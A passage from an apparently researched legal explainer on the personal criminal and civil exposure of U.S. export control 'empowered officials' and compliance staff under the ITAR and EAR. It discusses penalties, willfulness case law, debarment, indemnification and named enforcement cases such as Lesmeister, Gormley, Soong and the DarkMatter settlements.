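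None of these accounts describes an empowered official who refused to sign, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen to one. Raytheon attributed the reassignment to mistakes in test data, and the Tennessee company cited false time records. An employer that dismissed its empowered official would probably also give a reason unrelated to exports, and the two sides would then argue over the real reason. A dated, written refusal would help the official show the order of events.

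### When the official must tell the government

The ITAR does not generally require anyone to report a violation. Baker McKenzie's *DDTC Issues New FAQs on ITAR Violations, Disclosures, Debarments, Rescissions, and Reinstatements* reports that DDTC confirmed this in November 2021, although the agency strongly encourages disclosure. *Understanding ITAR Mandatory Disclosures and the “Duty to Inform” DDTC* (Torres, Edwards and Dieter, 2023) treats the exceptions as a separate duty to inform the agency.

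The main exception is section 126.1(e), which concerns countries to which the United States restricts or prohibits arms exports, including China, Iran and North Korea. Under the text on FindLaw, any person who "knows or has reason to know" of a proposed or actual transfer covered by the section must immediately inform DDTC. This duty falls personally on the official, and equally on an engineer or salesperson who discovers the problem. Ignoring an obvious warning is no defense, because the duty covers people who had reason to know. It can also apply before anything has moved, for instance when a salesperson has sent a Chinese buyer a proposal detailed enough to support a decision to purchase.

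Part 127 describes this duty as also covering transfers to citizens of the listed countries, so it can arise inside an American office. If a company gives a Chinese engineer on a work visa access to controlled missile drawings without authorization, it must tell DDTC, even if nobody intended any harm.

For most other violations, the company can choose whether to disclose, but a disclosure earns credit only if it reaches DDTC before the government learns substantially the same facts from another source and opens an inquiry. DDTC may still refer the case to the Justice Department, which does not have to give the disclosure any weight.

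A report required by section 126.1(e) does not need the senior management authorization that voluntary disclosures require under both the ITAR and the EAR. If the chief executive tells the official to keep quiet about a sale to Iran, the official must report it anyway. The chief executive may also be breaking the law by giving that instruction, since Part 127 prohibits knowingly causing someone to omit a required act.

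DDTC's guidelines recommend anonymous reporting channels within the company and assurances against retaliation, but they do not give a dismissed employee a legal claim. The defense contractor statute protects disclosures to particular recipients, including Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement agencies and Defense Department staff who oversee contracts. It does not name DDTC. An official who makes the report that section 126.1(e) requires may therefore have to argue that DDTC, the State Department's licensing office, counts as a law enforcement agency. Sending a copy to an inspector general would be safer.

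## What penalties an individual can face

An empowered official who signs a false application can face prison, fines and exclusion from the export business. Neither the AECA nor the ITAR has a separate offense for empowered officials. The penalties apply to any "person" who breaks the rules, so the official faces the same penalties as a salesperson, engineer or chief executive who took part.

An empowered official's position differs from other employees' mainly in the evidence of what the official knew. A signed application shows that the official vouched for its contents, and the appointment letter and training records suggest that the official understood the rules, as section 120.67 requires. A salesperson might persuade a jury that they had never heard of export licensing, but an empowered official would have little chance of doing so. The official's realistic defense is a mistake about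 the facts, such as having believed a customer's lie.

### The maximum penalties

The AECA's criminal provision, quoted in full in the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Mark Henry* (2018), covers willful violations of the arms export rules. It also covers anyone who willfully misstates or omits a material fact in a license application. A false application can therefore be a crime even if DDTC rejects it and nothing ships.

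The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, sets the same criminal maximums (U.S. Code, *§4819 Penalties*), but its civil maximums differ.

| Penalty | Arms exports (AECA and ITAR) | Commerce-controlled exports, including AI chips (Export Control Reform Act and EAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Prison, per violation | Up to 20 years | Up to 20 years |
| Criminal fine, per violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
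| Civil penalty, per violation | Up to $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | Up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Exclusion from exports after a conviction | Three years, with no automatic return | Up to ten years |

The Department of State (2025) set the arms figure in January 2025. The Commerce figure comes from *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules. Agencies normally raise these amounts every January. They could not in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped publication of the October 2025 price index needed for the calculation, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

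For the Oregon manufacturer's $600,000 camera sale, the maximum penalty would be the fixed amount for arms, $1,271,078, because twice the transaction value is slightly less, at $1.2 million. If Commerce controlled the cameras, the maximum would be $1.2 million. For a $50 million order, it would be $100 million under either system. A single sale can also involve several violations, since the application, the invoice and the customs filing may each contain the same false statement.

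A separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie to the government about a material fact. The ITAR applies that law to false statements in export documents, and the law also covers lies to investigators. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Pheerayuth Burden* (2019), federal agents opened an interview by warning a freight forwarder that lying to them could mean up to five years in prison. An official who signed an application honestly could still commit this offense by later lying to investigators to protect the company.

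### What counts as willful

A violation is willful only if the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but courts have disagreed about how much of the law the defendant must have known. In the leading cases, defendants said they did not know that their goods were on the Munitions List.

John Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of military drones with plasma devices. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled material and took project documents to China. On appeal, he argued that the jury had to find that he knew the items were on the Munitions List. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding that it was enough that he knew his conduct was unlawful. The court also approved a jury instruction that conduct was not willful if it resulted from negligence or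 accident, or if the defendant believed in good faith that it was lawful.

The evidence against Roth included a subcontract he had signed acknowledging that the work was subject to export controls. The university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, had also told him that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it abroad. In a company, an empowered official might write such a warning, which would help show that the official had acted properly. But if an official signs despite a warning from an engineer or shipping clerk, that warning could be used as evidence against the official, as Witherspoon's was against Roth.

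Roth also took a controlled proposal to China on his laptop and argued that he had never opened the file. The Sixth Circuit upheld that conviction too, because he had discussed the underlying information with a colleague and knew that it was controlled. The same reasoning could defeat an official's defense that they signed without reading, if someone had already told them what was wrong with the deal.

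The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Brian Bishop* (2014) took the same view of willfulness. Bishop, a State Department employee, tried to send nearly 10,000 rounds of ammunition to Jordan with his household goods, and signed an inventory that listed them as weights. He argued that only some of the ammunition was on the Munitions List and that he had not known which. The judges held that knowing generally that the export was illegal was enough to prove willfulness. They said the statute balances punishing people who intentionally break the law against the risk of catching those who make honest mistakes.

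The D.C. Circuit surveyed these cases and found that most appeals courts agreed. The Fifth and Seventh Circuits had required that the defendant know the goods were on the Munitions List. But the Fifth Circuit ruled before the Supreme Court's main decisions on willfulness, and the Seventh Circuit did not discuss those decisions. The disagreement would seldom help an empowered official, because someone who signs a State Department application for a camera has presumably decided that the camera is on the list.

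The guilty knowledge must concern the export charged. Pheerayuth Burden, the freight forwarder in the D.C. case, had hidden gun parts among other goods and falsified customs forms. He said he was trying to evade Thai customs and taxes. The judges threw out his convictions because of a separate error over a witness's testimony. They also said a new jury should be told not to treat evidence that he cheated Thai customs as proof that he knew the US export was illegal.

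### Civil penalties without proof of intent

Civil penalties are generally a matter of strict liability, so the government does not have to prove even carelessness. The U.S. Code still allows Commerce to base the amount on the violator's culpability and cooperation.

The two systems differ over people who contribute to someone else's violation. A salesperson might "cause" a violation by giving the official a false end user, so that the official signs in good faith. A warehouse manager could "aid" one by relabeling crates to hide their destination. Under Part 127 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a person is liable for causing or aiding a violation only if they acted "knowingly or willfully".

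The corresponding Commerce rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 764.2 Violations*, also covers anyone who permits or approves a violation, but it has no such qualifier. FedEx argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers by imposing strict liability for causing, aiding or abetting, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument, according to JD Supra's *FedEx Held Liable for Act Done*. An executive who approves a shipment of AI chips without knowing that it is illegal could therefore owe a civil penalty under the EAR. If the shipment were missile parts instead, the ITAR's rule on causing and aiding would not apply to that executive.

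Under the Export Control Reform Act, a certification or other statement to Commerce also remains in effect after someone makes it. If that person receives information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to a material change, they must notify Commerce immediately and in writing. The ITAR generally does not require the Oregon official to report the diverted cameras, but someone who had made the same statement to Commerce would have to correct it.

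### *Trek Leather* and personal civil liability

An official might argue that only the company should face any civil penalty for a false application, since the company is the applicant. The best-known authority against that argument is a customs case about imported suits.

Harish Shadadpuri was the president of Trek Leather, which had supplied fabric to the foreign manufacturers making its suits. The import paperwork left out the cost of that fabric, which reduced the duty owed. According to a summary of the Federal Circuit's *United States v. Trek Leather, Inc* (2014), the trial court found Shadadpuri personally liable for gross negligence. A three-judge appeals panel reversed the penalty. According to JD Supra, the panel thought the government first had to "pierce the corporate veil", that is, persuade a court to disregard the legal separation between a company and the people behind it.

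The full appeals court then reinstated the penalty. The statute forbids any "person" to "introduce" goods into the country through false statements, and the judges held that Shadadpuri was a person and that arranging the shipments counted as introducing the goods. The government did not need to pierce the corporate veil because it was penalizing him for his own acts.

The export lawyer Stephen Wagner argued in *Personal Liability for Export Violations* (2015) that the same reasoning could apply to exporters, since the export rules also refer to any "person". This is persuasive for the EAR, because "cause", "permit" and "approve" cover at least as much conduct as "introduce". It would be difficult to argue that a manager who personally approved an illegal shipment did none of these things.

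Wagner's argument is weaker for the ITAR. He relies on a provision that makes a company holding a license responsible for what its employees do with the goods abroad, which does not make the employees themselves responsible. A better basis would be the ban on using an export document that contains a false statement. That ban does not require knowledge, and an official who signs and submits an application has arguably used the document.

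Wagner also reads *Trek Leather* too broadly, as allowing penalties against officers who did not themselves do anything the statute forbids. The case gives the government little help against a chief executive who knew nothing about a shipment, but it would be more useful against the person who handled it. Faegre Drinker's *Full Court of Appeals Finds Customs Civil Penalty Statute Applies* similarly warns that import managers and customs compliance staff could face greater risk because they often do the same things Shadadpuri did. The closest equivalent in arms exports is the empowered official.

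*Trek Leather* does not bind State or Commerce in export cases, and the customs statute expressly covers negligence. But the government did not need the decision to fine individuals. In *United States of America v. Robert E. Meyer* (1988), the First Circuit upheld a $5,000 civil fine against a Massachusetts lawyer under Commerce's rules against taking part in foreign boycotts. Meyer had completed a Saudi trademark form that asked about his client's business ties to Israel, and had not reported it. Wagner knew of no individual who had paid a civil penalty for an employer's export violations. Meyer was acting for a client, not an employer, so his case is not quite a counterexample, but it shows that someone handling another party's paperwork can owe a penalty personally.

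### Losing the right to take part in exports

For someone who works in export compliance, exclusion may matter more than a fine. State's policy is to impose a three-year debarment on anyone convicted of violating the AECA or conspiring to do so. The person must then apply for reinstatement and wait for approval. State can also debar someone without a conviction, generally for three years, if it establishes a violation serious enough to suggest that the person cannot be trusted to follow the rules in future.

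An empowered official cannot do the job while debarred. Moving to another export role would also be difficult, because anyone who knows of the debarment needs the State Department's written permission before taking part in an ITAR transaction that might benefit the debarred person.

A conviction under one set of rules can affect a person's position under the other. After Bishop's conviction under the AECA, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an *Order Denying Export Privileges* against him. According to University of Rochester guidance, such an order bars a person from any transaction subject to the EAR, and other people may not take part in such an export with them. Conversely, the list in the eCFR's *U.S. criminal statutes* includes the Export Control Reform Act. State presumes that it will refuse licenses involving anyone convicted under the laws on that list, and the rule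 sets no end date for that presumption.

Exclusion can affect an official who has broken no rule. To prevent evasion, the State Department may extend a company's debarment to people connected with it, including those who hold a "position of responsibility" there. The official would get notice and a chance to respond.

### Three officials, one false application

Suppose three officials, Alvarez, Brandt and Cole, each sign the same application for the Oregon manufacturer's cameras. It states that all 60 are for the Canadian army. But the Canadian builder intends to send a dozen to a customer in the Middle East, and the government finds out after the cameras have shipped.

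Alvarez had read in the trade press about the builder's Middle Eastern order and asked about it. The builder sent her a forged contract showing that those vehicles would use a different camera, and she checked the number of Canadian vehicles against the number of cameras. She committed no crime because she believed the application was true. On a strict reading of the ITAR, she might still owe a civil penalty, because the ban on false documents has no exception for people deceived by a customer. But DDTC would have little reason to pursue her, and her record of the checks would be a strong argument against debarment.

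Brandt read the same article and did not ask. If he forgot to ask or did not see the article's relevance, he was negligent, which is not enough for a conviction. If he kept quiet because he expected the answer to end the sale, prosecutors could argue "conscious avoidance", deliberately avoiding confirmation of something that is probably true.

Mark Henry ran an arms export business from his home in Queens and sent material used in rockets and missiles to Taiwan without a license. He testified that he had not seen the license warnings in his emails, and his father testified that he had often written to the supplier under his son's name. The Second Circuit held that jurors could infer knowledge if Henry was aware of a high probability that the exports were unlawful and deliberately ignored it, unless he actually believed they were lawful. Such conscious avoidance can substitute for knowledge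 but not for willfulness, so the jurors also had to find that he intended to do something the law forbids.

Prosecutors would have to show that Brandt strongly suspected the cameras were going to the Middle East. They could more easily show that he knew naming a false end user was illegal, because knowing that was part of his job. An email telling a salesperson not to ask the builder until the license arrived could turn a civil case into a criminal one. Even without one, he faces a civil penalty and possibly debarment, since an official who ignores warnings is hard to trust with future applications.

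Cole knew about the dozen cameras and signed anyway. He could face one AECA charge for the false application, another for the unlicensed export, and a third under the general false-statement law. Together they carry up to 45 years in prison, though actual sentences are usually far shorter. A conviction would also lead to debarment, and State could add a civil penalty. If Cole's boss had told him to sign, Cole would still be guilty, and the boss could face charges for inducing the violation.

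### Who pays the fines and legal costs

Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribing foreign officials, a company may not directly or indirectly pay a criminal fine imposed on its employee. Neither the penalty section of the Export Control Reform Act nor the AECA's criminal provision contains such a ban. Whether an exporter can pay an official's fine therefore depends mostly on state corporate law, the company's own rules and any contract it has with the official.

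Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, lets a company reimburse an employee's legal costs, settlements and fines if the employee acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was not against the company's interests. In a criminal case, the employee must also have had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. Alvarez would qualify, Cole would not, and Brandt might if he had only been careless.

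A company may be allowed to pay an official's legal costs without being required to. Delaware requires companies to reimburse certain senior officers who defend themselves successfully, but an empowered official in middle management may not be among them. Wagner advises people in export roles to ask for indemnification (a promise from the company to cover such costs) and proper insurance, and suggests checking the company's bylaws and board resolutions. Before signing the first application, an official should ideally get a written commitment that includes paying lawyers as the bills arrive, because reimbursement after a two-year investigation is little help to someone who could not afford a lawyer at the start.

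Directors' and officers' insurance typically pays for legal defense and some settlements. Policies often exclude fines and penalties, or cover them only where the law allows. They also usually exclude deliberate crimes once a court has made a final finding. Some define "insured person" too narrowly to include a compliance manager. An empowered official therefore needs to check whether the policy covers their position and whether it pays for a government investigation before formal charges.

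The company's interests may also differ from the official's during an investigation. McGuireWoods' *Violations of the ITAR, EAR or OFAC Regulations* (2014) describes a Justice Department policy at the time of not prosecuting companies that made complete voluntary disclosures. The policy did not apply to individuals. A company could therefore protect itself by making a disclosure that named its official as the person responsible. The official would need a separate lawyer, and an indemnification agreement should cover the cost.

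## Cases brought against individuals

The State Department has punished at least one empowered official by name. LeAnne Lesmeister was the senior export compliance officer at a Honeywell aerospace facility in Clearwater, Florida, and had worked in export compliance for the company for 27 years. According to the department's *Administrative Debarment of LeAnne Lesmeister under the Arms Export Control Act* (2013), she forged State Department authorizations and presented them to Honeywell as genuine. Honeywell relied on them and exported defense articles and technical data without the department's approval.

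Export Law Blog's *DIY Licensing Results in DDTC Debarrment* (2013) describes Lesmeister's method, as set out in DDTC's charging letter. Some of the fake licenses carried numbers from real ones that DDTC had issued to Honeywell for other products, or to unrelated companies. Lesmeister also sent colleagues progress reports, telling one of them to expect approval of an agreement "within about a week at max". DDTC noted that the forgeries had blurry scans, page numbers out of order, and destination countries that did not match the end users. When Honeywell used one of the forged licenses for a shipment to Argentina, US Customs rejected it because the license number was not in the government's export system. Honeywell fired her in June 2012 and disclosed the violations.

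DDTC charged Lesmeister with 21 violations in July 2013. She did not answer, and State for the first time referred an unanswered charging letter to an administrative law judge. That November the Acting Assistant Secretary debarred her for three years. State imposed no fine, and its review had found no direct harm to national security, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Debars Former Honeywell International Employee for Export Violations* (2013). In that announcement, State also warned export staff that their employers could not shield them from penalties for their own violations.

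Lesmeister's position probably made the fraud easier. If colleagues learn about a license only from the official who applied for it, they have no independent way to know that it exists. Customs exposed one forgery by looking up the license number, and a second Honeywell employee with access to DDTC's records might have done the same years earlier. When a company makes one informed person responsible for applications, someone else should check that person's work.

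### Two compliance employees who went to prison

Timothy Gormley was the export control manager at Amplifier Research, a Pennsylvania company that makes microwave amplifiers. The amplifiers can be used for radar jamming and weapons guidance, so many of them needed a Commerce Department license for most destinations outside Europe. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *North Wales Man Sentenced For Illegally Exporting Goods*, he altered the invoices and shipping papers on some orders to hide the amplifiers' classification, so that they appeared not to need a license, and entered a false license number on others. He also lied to colleagues about which licenses existed. This led to at least 50 unlicensed exports between 2006 and 2011, to destinations including China, India and Russia.

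Gormley said he had been overwhelmed at work and "too busy" to obtain the licenses, and he offered no other excuse. Prosecutors did not mention any bribe when they announced the sentence, so he may well have been telling the truth about his motive. Typing in a false number takes seconds and avoids an application that takes time and can delay an order.

Amplifier Research disclosed the violations to Commerce in November 2011. Prosecutors charged Gormley in August 2012, and he pleaded guilty that October to five counts under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which then provided the legal authority for the EAR. On January 17, 2013, a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, three years of supervised release and a $1,000 fine, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Summary of Major U.S. Export Enforcement* (2013). The Bureau of Industry and Security also denied him export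 privileges.

Lesmeister's conduct was similar to Gormley's, but Export Law Blog had found no sign of a criminal charge against her by December 2013. It suggested that fear of prosecution might explain why she had not answered DDTC. The destinations may explain some of the difference in treatment, since Gormley had sent military-grade equipment to China and Russia. His judge cited the risk to the community and the need for deterrence.

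BIS fined Amplifier Research $500,000 but suspended the fine, and required a full compliance audit. According to settlement papers discussed on Export Law Blog, the company had never audited its export program while Gormley ran it. BIS also charged the company with acting "with knowledge" of the illegal exports. Export Law Blog objected that the EAR do not explain when one employee's knowledge becomes the company's, and that BIS had not pointed to any warning signs that senior managers ignored. The objection is somewhat persuasive, since Gormley had been deceiving his colleagues. But if BIS can attribute a dishonest manager's knowledge to the company, the company has a strong reason to have someone else check that manager's files.

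Jonathan Soong also profited from his position. He worked for Universities Space Research Association (USRA), a nonprofit that sold licenses for Army flight-control software under a NASA contract. According to the charging document, *United States of America v. Jonathan Soong* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2022), his job was to sell the licenses, screen the customers and send out the software. BIS warns against combining sales and compliance in this way. Soong took export control training every year, so he would have had trouble claiming he didn't know the rules.

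In April 2017 Beihang University in Beijing asked to buy CIFER, a program that models an aircraft from flight-test data. The program was in the EAR's least restricted category, but selling it to Beihang required a license because the university had been on Commerce's Entity List of restricted foreign parties since 2001 for its work on rockets and drones. Soong's screening caught the problem. He told the university that the order had raised "some red flags" and asked whether it had ties to another organization that could make the purchase. Nine days later he emailed a colleague two printouts showing that Beihang was on the list.

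Soong went ahead with the sale. The invoice named an intermediary, Beijing Rainbow, which paid $2,182 in January 2018, and Soong sent the university its working software key that July. He also directed tens of thousands of dollars from software sales into his own account, according to *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of Company That Self-Disclosed Export Control Offenses*. When NASA asked about sales to China, he lied to USRA and fabricated evidence that he had investigated the buyers. He admitted the truth only after USRA's lawyers confronted him with contradictory evidence.

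Soong pleaded guilty in January 2023 and received a 20-month prison sentence that April, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *In re Universities Space Research Association*. The court also ordered him to pay $168,885 in restitution, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notes in its order on his export privileges.

USRA reported Soong within days of learning that he had acted willfully, before it had finished its own investigation. It also repaid the money, improved its controls and disciplined a supervisor who had failed to oversee him. In April 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute USRA, partly because the company had handed over evidence against Soong. That outcome seems fair because investigators concluded that Soong had acted alone. But a company has the same incentive to report an employee whose guilt is much less clear, or who was under pressure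 from a manager.

### Owners and executives

In January 2022 DDTC settled with Leonid Volfson and his company, Torrey Pines Logic, a San Diego maker of optical equipment. *U.S. Department of State Concludes $840,000 Settlement of Alleged Export Violations* (U.S. State Department, 2022) names both as parties. Volfson was the company's chief executive, president and sole owner, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Latest ITAR Consent Agreement Reveals Key Enforcement Trends*, which summarizes the five charges.

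The first charge concerned two thermal imaging systems that Customs seized from carry-on luggage on a flight to Singapore. Torres Trade Law's *Five Lessons from DDTC's Most Recent Consent Agreement* identifies the traveler as Volfson himself. DDTC also alleged that Torrey Pines had shipped other defense articles as though Commerce controlled them. The company had asked State to rule on these products and said it was treating one version as ITAR-controlled in the meantime, but its invoices showed 13 exports of that version while the request was pending. The destinations in the charging letter included China, Russia and Lebanon, according to WorldECR's *DDTC posts details of Torrey Pines Logic settlement* (2022). The other charges covered work on arms transactions while the company was ineligible, unauthorized exports to Japan, and missing records.

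The penalty was $840,000, with half suspended on condition that it went toward compliance. The maximum for five violations would have been about $6.4 million. Rubenfeld (2022) reports in *California Firm Reaches Settlement Over U.S. Defense Export Control Violations* that Volfson and the company both agreed to pay. Being named makes less financial difference to a sole owner than it might seem, because any penalty on the company reduces the value of what he owns. It probably matters more if the company closes, since DDTC could still hold him to the agreement.

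In November 2022 the Justice Department announced criminal charges against Quadrant Magnetics, a Kentucky supplier of rare-earth magnets, and three individuals. It accused them of sending about 70 drawings containing controlled technical data to a Chinese company between 2012 and 2018 without a license, and of supplying Chinese-made magnets for American military aircraft in breach of Pentagon purchasing rules. These are only accusations, but they show that prosecutors will charge people inside an established supplier as well as the company.

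DDTC does not always name an executive who took part in a violation. In 2016 it settled with Microwave Engineering Corporation of Massachusetts over controlled technical data that the company's president had personally given to a Chinese employee on several occasions, according to Steptoe's *Massachusetts Company Hit with ITAR Penalty*. The president had also pleaded guilty in an unrelated ITAR case on the day the company submitted its disclosure, so DDTC may have seen little point in adding a civil charge against him or her. According to Mondaq's *VTA Telecom Corporation Enters Into Consent Agreement*, DDTC's 2023 settlement with VTA Telecom also named only the company, although DDTC counted senior management's participation as an aggravating factor.

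Employees of large companies seem even less likely to face a civil charge. RTX's settlement covered employees who had hand-carried defense articles to countries subject to arms restrictions, according to the State Department's *U.S. Department of State Concludes $200 Million Settlement Resolving Export Violations*. That seems worse than carrying two thermal imagers to Singapore, but the agreement was with RTX alone. One likely reason is that Volfson owned and ran his company, so DDTC could attribute its decisions to him. At RTX, DDTC blamed the company's systems, and RTX had voluntarily disclosed all the violations.

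### The DarkMatter settlements

Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke faced civil charges with no company as co-respondent. All three had worked for CyberPoint, an American company that provided cyber services to the government of the United Arab Emirates with DDTC's approval. In late 2015 and early 2016 the Emirati government moved the work to a local competitor, DarkMatter, which hired several of CyberPoint's American managers. According to the U.S. State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), the new group worked in the same building, at the same terminals, for the same customer, and DarkMatter offered the managers better pay.

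DDTC's approval belonged to CyberPoint, however, so the men could not rely on it at DarkMatter. Under the ITAR, an American who helps a foreign person develop or use a defense article provides a "defense service", which needs approval even if no goods leave the country. CyberPoint's staff and lawyers had warned the men that they would need their own approval to continue the work at DarkMatter. According to DDTC, they neither sought nor obtained it. Baier and Adams helped build "zero-click" systems, which can break into a device without its owner clicking on anything. DDTC said these systems could reach tens of millions of devices.

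In September 2021 the three men entered into a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the defendants meet certain terms. They admitted the facts and, according to the Justice Department's announcement, agreed to pay about $1.7 million between them. DDTC then charged each of them with one ITAR violation. It treated their failure to disclose as an aggravating factor and said it would have refused permission for some of the work. In June 2022 Baier and Adams signed consent agreements accepting three-year debarments, with no civil fine. They settled "without admitting or denying the allegations", although they had already admitted the same facts to prosecutors under oath.

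Gericke worked at DarkMatter until 2019, but his charge covered only October 2016 to February 2017 because he stopped being a US person that February. The case depended closely on each man's own legal status. An engineer at an American exporter ordinarily works under the company's license, but DarkMatter was a foreign company, so the Americans themselves were supplying the service and needed permission. The settlements are therefore a poor guide to how DDTC would treat an empowered official who signs on an employer's behalf. Like Roth's earlier criminal case, however, they suggest that disregarding a specific warning from a lawyer makes personal charges more likely.

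### How often DDTC names an individual

Public reports show at least 26 DDTC consent agreements since 2010, five of which name an individual. Three of those five arose from the DarkMatter case.

| Period | Agreements identified | Individuals named |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 4 | None |
| 2014–2019 | 9 | Marc Turi |
| 2021–2022 | 6 | Leonid Volfson, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams, Daniel Gericke |
| 2023–August 2026 | 7 | None |

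The figures for 2014 to 2019 come from the export lawyer Johanna Reeves, whose list includes a 2016 oversight agreement with a company already under debarment. Marc Turi and his company, Turi Defense Group, settled in 2016 over unauthorized arms brokering and a proposal to a prohibited destination. Volfson was also named alongside a business that bore his name or belonged to him.

The earliest agreements in the count are with Xe Services in 2010 and BAE Systems plc in 2011, both covered in Mondaq's *BAE Systems Settles Civil Charges of ITAR Violations for $79 Million*. BakerHostetler's *State Department Consent Agreements with Aeroflex, Inc. and Meggitt-USA, Inc* reports two more in August 2013. For 2021, Torres Law's *Noteworthy ITAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* (2022) lists settlements with Keysight and Honeywell.

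The 2023 agreements were with VTA Telecom, 3D Systems (Export Compliance Daily, *US Fines 3D Printing Company for Illegal Tech Exports, Including to China*, 2024) and Island Pyrochemical (Torres Trade Law, *State Department Publishes Third Consent Agreement of the Year*, 2023). In 2024 DDTC settled with RTX, Boeing (Wedgeworth and Kyle, *DDTC Goes Back-To-Basics in Boeing Settlement*, 2024) and Precision Castparts (WTTL, *DDTC Settles with Precision Castparts*). The latest agreement is with BAE Systems, Inc., for $36 million (Global Sanctions, *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement*, 2026).

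This count is incomplete. It includes no agreements from 2012, 2020 or 2025, and may have gaps in the first few years. The missing cases could involve more individuals, although the total is unlikely to be much larger. Torres Law found 64 published DDTC actions from 1978 to 2021, never more than five in a year.

The count also excludes people whom State punished by other means. Lesmeister is not in it because she never signed an agreement. State separately publishes notices of people debarred after AECA convictions, as it did in June 2023. Most personal exclusions from the arms trade probably come from those convictions, since DDTC rarely settles with individuals.

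Honeywell's 2021 agreement cost $13 million and covered 34 violations, including the export to China of engineering drawings for parts of the F-35 and F-22 fighters. Honeywell had told DDTC in 2016 that it had fixed the problem, but in 2018 a team in its supply-chain organization introduced a new review process that misclassified some drawings and did not check others. State concluded that some of the exports had harmed national security, whereas it had found no direct harm in Lesmeister's case. Yet DDTC charged Lesmeister personally, while in the Honeywell case it charged only the company. The amount of damage therefore cannot explain who gets charged, and deliberate deception looks like a better explanation.

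### Applications signed in good faith

No empowered official appears to have been punished in a published DDTC or Justice Department case for an application the official honestly believed to be true. Lesmeister forged government approvals, and in the Darling case DDTC charged only the company.

The Island Pyrochemical case comes closer to being about false applications. DDTC alleged that the company had arranged a sale of ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel, from China to Brazil without authorization, and had misstated the roles of the Chinese and Brazilian companies on its license applications. Somebody must have signed those applications, and charging the signer was at least legally possible. DDTC settled with the company, as Torres Trade Law reports.

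The willfulness requirement would explain the lack of criminal cases but not the lack of civil ones, which probably has more to do with DDTC's practical interests. A company can pay a larger fine, hire a special compliance officer and review every product it makes. Fining a middle manager would achieve none of this, and it might discourage other officials from fully disclosing their mistakes.

But most of what happens to officials is not public. Even five public actions a year would be fewer than one for every hundred disclosures the State Department expects. According to Miller & Chevalier, the usual alternative is a "no-action letter", which closes a matter without a penalty. DDTC presumably knows from the disclosures the names of many officials who signed something that turned out to be wrong, but the public cannot see how many received a warning.

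Employers can also punish people without the government's involvement. USRA disciplined Soong's supervisor, which the Justice Department mentioned without naming the supervisor. Honeywell fired Lesmeister more than a year before State charged her. An official who made an honest mistake might lose a bonus, a promotion or a job, and people outside the company might not know why. The record therefore shows only that the government seldom, if ever, publicly punishes honest signers, not how often employers punish them.

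### Who gets punished, and for what

Criminal cases against individuals are much more common than civil ones, but few of the defendants work in compliance. In the Justice Department's 2013 summary of major cases, Gormley appears among brokers, smugglers and business owners. Christopher Tappin, a British businessman, received 33 months for helping to ship missile batteries toward Iran using false papers. Mohammed Hajian received four years for sending about $10 million worth of computers to Iran through the United Arab Emirates. The department's *Summary of Major U.S. Export Enforcement* (2017) includes Alexander Fishenko, who received ten years in a case about supplying microelectronics to Russia. These summaries cover only selected cases, so they cannot show what share of all defendants held each kind of job.

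Recent cases look similar. In January 2026, a federal court in Oregon sentenced Sanjay Kaushik, of Delhi, to 30 months for conspiring to send aviation parts and a flight control system to Russia. *Delhi, India Man Sentenced for Conspiring to Illegally Export Aviation Components* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2026) describes repeated, profitable deals involving sanctioned Russian entities. The August 2026 settlement over 104 alleged violations, 38 of them exports of technical data to China, was with a company, BAE Systems, Inc., rather than an individual. The company had disclosed the violations itself.

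Salespeople can also go to prison. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Illegal Export Attempt Results in Jail Time* describes a former salesman who received a 44-month sentence for conspiring to send heavy machinery to Iran. He and his partners used a distributor in Iraq as the apparent buyer, which caused the freight forwarder to file false information. An empowered official reviewing the deal would have seen an ordinary Iraqi customer, whereas the salesman who was punished knew where the machines were going.

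In nearly all of these cases, the individual either deceived someone or went ahead after a specific warning. Owners and brokers face the most personal risk because they make the deals and collect the profits. Compliance employees have faced personal punishment when they forged records that others relied on or, in Soong's case, helped a prohibited buyer evade screening. Carelessness has mostly led to penalties for the company, even when State found that the carelessness had harmed national security.

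The personal penalties in the statute are therefore mostly a remote threat to an honest empowered official. The harder case is someone like Brandt, who suspects that an application is false and signs without asking. The law allows prosecutors to charge him, but no published case shows them charging an empowered official on that basis.

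## Two other designs: settlement compliance officers and Germany's export officer

An empowered official works for the company whose deals they review, often several levels below its chief executive, and answers mainly for the applications they sign. Regulators have also tried giving the job to someone with a different rank or a different boss. In some settlements, DDTC requires the company to appoint a special compliance officer, who reports to both the government and the chief executive. Germany holds a member of the company's top management responsible for its exports, even if specialists handle the details.

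### The officer in the RTX agreement

RTX accepted a special compliance officer in August 2024 as part of its $200 million settlement with the State Department. RTX's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing for investors, reproduces the agreement in full. RTX had 30 days to propose at least three candidates and say which one it preferred. The director of DDTC's compliance office then had to approve the choice in writing.

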